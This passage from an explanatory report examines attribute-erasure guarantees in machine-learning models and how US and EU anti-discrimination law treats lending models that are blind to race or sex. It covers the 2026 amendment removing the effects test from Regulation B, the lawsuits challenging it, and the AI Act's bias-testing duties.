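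| Autoencoder | Full erasure with the most information kept, if reconstruction is perfect and independence exact | How close training comes to these conditions |
| Obliviator | Zero HSIC means independence, under suitable conditions | Near-chance accuracy for the classifiers tested |
| Editing race and gender directions | Nothing about the remaining bias | Gaps below 2.5 points in the settings tested |

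The impossibility theorems don't depend on these measurements, and a better training method cannot overcome them. The positive results are narrower, because when one classifier fails to find an attribute, another might still find it. The two-number example would pass a test with logistic regression even though one multiplication reveals everyone's sex.

An eraser's guarantees also depend on the model's current weights, because the eraser is fitted to the representations those weights produce. If the employer retrains the model, the representations change, and the employer has to fit and test the eraser again. Tying weights doesn't have this limitation, because it guarantees invariance whatever values the weights take.

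## Does the law treat ignoring an attribute as enough?

Under a US lending regulation that changed in July 2026, a lender that ignores race and sex usually complies, unless it deliberately uses something else as a substitute for them. But in US home lending and employment, and under European Union law, a company that ignores them may still have to justify unequal results.

### Use of an attribute and unequal results

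US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The employer required diplomas and test scores that excluded Black workers far more often than White ones, and it had not shown that these requirements predicted job performance.

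Suppose a lender's credit model never receives race as an input. It approves 600 of 1,000 White applicants and 420 of 1,000 Black applicants. The lender can prove that changing the race on any record would not change the decision. This proof rebuts the charge that the model used race as an input, but it is irrelevant to the 18-percentage-point gap in approval rates.

The invariance proof doesn't fully answer a charge of disparate treatment either, because it doesn't show why someone chose the function's inputs. In the earlier example, a bank accepts everyone from two all-White zip codes, and its rule never uses race. If the managers chose those zip codes to keep Black applicants out, the bank has still treated people differently because of race.

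The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. For almost fifty years Regulation B, which implements the act, recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". The test had three steps:

1. Does the practice have a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group?
2. If so, does it meet a legitimate business need?
3. Could the lender meet that need as well in a way that has a less unequal effect?

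In the example, the gap settles the first question, and predicting who will repay is a legitimate need, so the case depends on the third question. Suppose another blind model predicts repayment equally well but approves 590 White and 500 Black applicants. Höltgen and Oliver showed that equally accurate models can differ this much. A lender that kept the original model could then lose the case, even though both models have the same structural guarantee.

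### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from its Regulation B in a rule that it published in the Federal Register on April 22, 2026, and that took effect on July 21. According to the new text in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The CFPB also deleted a warning that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could fail the test.

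Neutral criteria are still illegal in one case, when they work as proxies for protected characteristics and someone "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". So the bank with the all-White zip codes would break the law if its managers had that intention.

How the exception applies to proxies that a model learns by itself is less clear. In the earlier two-warehouse example, a model could identify every worker's sex from warehouse and shift, although nobody had chosen either feature for that purpose. The new wording seems to permit this. A harder case is a lender that discovers such a proxy in its model and keeps using it, because a court might infer intent from that decision.

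Some lenders asked the Bureau to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own results. Others wanted it to state that a statistical gap alone doesn't prove disparate treatment. The Bureau declined both, because it considered the first too detailed for a regulation and left the second to the courts.

### The argument over the text of the law

The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. It has accepted such claims under other laws largely because of phrases that refer to consequences. For example, the Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA bans discrimination only "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes, and the CFPB and its supporters read this as a ban on disparate treatment alone.

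Critics reply that the Court used the words "on the basis of" when it described disparate impact in *Griggs*, shortly before Congress wrote ECOA. They also point out that the Fair Housing Act's section on property loans contains no phrase about consequences, yet the Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact.

The Bureau answers that the section on property loans also has an exemption for appraisers who consider factors other than race. The exemption would be pointless if only disparate treatment were illegal, and ECOA has no similar exemption. But the Bureau concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption long after it wrote the section, which weakens this answer.

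The legislative history of ECOA favours the critics. A 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) adds that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. The Bureau gives such evidence little weight because Congress enacted the text of the law, not the reports about it.

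### The argument over race-conscious choices

Supporters of the amendment also argue that the effects test pushes lenders to consider race. To avoid claims, a lender has to measure its results by race and may change a policy in response. The Bureau believes that this can lead lenders to treat similar people differently, which would raise constitutional problems. It also fears that the test discourages new methods, including AI models that could help lenders extend credit to more people.

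Opponents told the Bureau that it had given no examples of lenders basing policies on race for this reason. They also argued that credit differs from college admissions because approving one applicant doesn't require rejecting another. Their main concern about automated models is that intent is hard to prove. The National Fair Housing Alliance warns that a model can "bake in" past discrimination through the data its developers use.

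The two blind models in the example don't use race, but the lender needs data on race to discover that the second has a smaller gap, and it may choose that model for this reason. Critics of the amendment see this as removing an unnecessary barrier, since the second model predicts repayment equally well. Supporters can object that the lender has still made a decision because of race. A structural guarantee can't settle this dispute, because it applies to the model's decisions about applicants and not to the lender's choice between models.

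### Challenges in court

Two nonprofits, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, and two consultancies that test lenders' models sued the Bureau in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. They argue that the rule contradicts ECOA, that the Bureau didn't justify it properly and that its acting director holds his post unlawfully. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Written arguments are scheduled to run into January 2027.

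The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another suit in Massachusetts on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Neither court appears to have ruled by early December 2026.

Applicants can also sue lenders directly under ECOA, and courts don't have to accept the Bureau's reading in those cases. The Ninth Circuit accepted disparate impact claims under ECOA in 1982, and two other federal appeals courts have assumed without deciding that the act covers them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). A lender that relies only on the new rule is therefore taking a legal risk.

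### US laws that still cover results

The amendment doesn't affect other laws. The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in home loans and rentals, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers it in employment. A lender can therefore face a claim over a blind model for mortgages but might not face one over the same model for car loans. A gap alone is not enough to win a housing case, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision requires plaintiffs to show that a particular policy caused it.

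Federal agencies are now less likely to bring disparate-impact cases. An executive order of April 2025 told them to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing it. This leaves enforcement to private plaintiffs and the states. In September, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including those in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

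New Jersey adopted a detailed rule on disparate impact in December 2025. It covers home lending, and state officials have said that its provisions on automated decisions apply to lenders. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) summarises the complaint. According to the association, the rule lets a plaintiff rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, doesn't require the plaintiff to show that the gap between groups is large, and makes the lender prove that no less discriminatory method would achieve its goal. The association argues that the safest response would be to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids.

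### A proposed defence for blind algorithms

In August 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a rule that would have brought housing law closer to treating blindness to a protected attribute as enough. A company accused of disparate impact because of an algorithm could have defended itself by listing the model's main inputs and showing that none was a substitute or "close proxy" for a protected attribute, and that the model predicted credit risk or served a similar valid purpose.

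This defence is weak because it applies to inputs one at a time. Warehouse and shift would each pass, although together they reveal every worker's sex.

The department left the defence for algorithms out of its final rule in September 2020. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked that rule before it took effect, and in 2023 the department restored its earlier standard.

### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

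EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, even unintentionally, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. EU directives apply this test to race and sex in services offered to the public, including loans. For religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, they cover employment but not lending, although some countries' own laws go further.

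A case from Bulgaria shows how the test applies to a proxy. An electricity company put meters out of reach, about six metres above the ground, in a district where most residents were Roma, and at an ordinary height elsewhere. The company chose where to do this by district, not ethnicity, and said it wanted to prevent tampering. The EU's highest court held in 2015 that the practice could be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to ethnic origin. Otherwise it could still be indirect discrimination, unless the company showed that the practice was necessary and did not cause excessive harm.

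Correlation with a protected attribute doesn't make a factor illegal. EU law has banned insurers from using sex to set individual prices since December 2012. But under the European Commission's guidelines, a car insurer can still charge more for powerful engines, which men drive more often, if engine size affects risk independently of the driver's sex.

### Bias testing under the EU's AI Act

Indirect discrimination can be hard for an applicant to prove, because European lenders often don't record ethnic origin. The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so their developers must examine the training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed these duties for credit models until December 2027. The act doesn't set a maximum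 gap between groups.

A developer can't measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing or estimating who belongs to them, but EU privacy law generally forbids processing data on ethnic origin. The AI Act therefore makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. Developers may use such data only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The 2026 amendments extended the exception beyond high-risk systems but still require that the use be strictly necessary. Developers don't need the exception for data on whether someone is male or female, because privacy law doesn't put those data in the same protected category.

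US lenders face a similar obstacle. Regulation B generally bars them from asking about race or sex, with some exceptions, such as when they test their own compliance.

### One blind model under each set of rules

The table shows how these rules apply to the model that approves 60% of White and 42% of Black applicants, assuming that nobody intended the gap and that the equally accurate model with the smaller gap was available.

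| Rules | Is ignoring race enough? | What the case depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA, as the CFPB now reads it | Yes | Whether anyone used a proxy on purpose |
| ECOA under the old effects test | No | Whether the alternative meets the lender's needs as well |
| Fair Housing Act, for a home loan | No | Whether the model caused the gap, and whether the alternative is as good |
| New Jersey's rule, for a home loan | No | Whether the lender can prove that no less discriminatory method exists |
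| The 2019 housing proposal | Almost | Whether any single input is a close proxy, and whether the model predicts risk |
| EU law on indirect discrimination | No | Whether the lender can show that this model is necessary |

Small changes to the facts can change these answers. If an email showed that a manager had added zip codes to exclude Black applicants, the lender would probably lose under every set of rules in the table. If no other model predicted repayment as accurately, the lender would have a much stronger defence under the rules that cover results, even with the same gap.

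The lender might instead train the model to equalise approval rates. Lohaus and colleagues found that such a model may learn to infer the hidden attribute. The proxy exception in Regulation B applies whether the lender intends to advantage or disadvantage people, so a rejected White applicant might sue for disparate treatment. The lender could still prove that its model never received race as an input, but the court would also have to decide whether the lender had designed the model to use a proxy.
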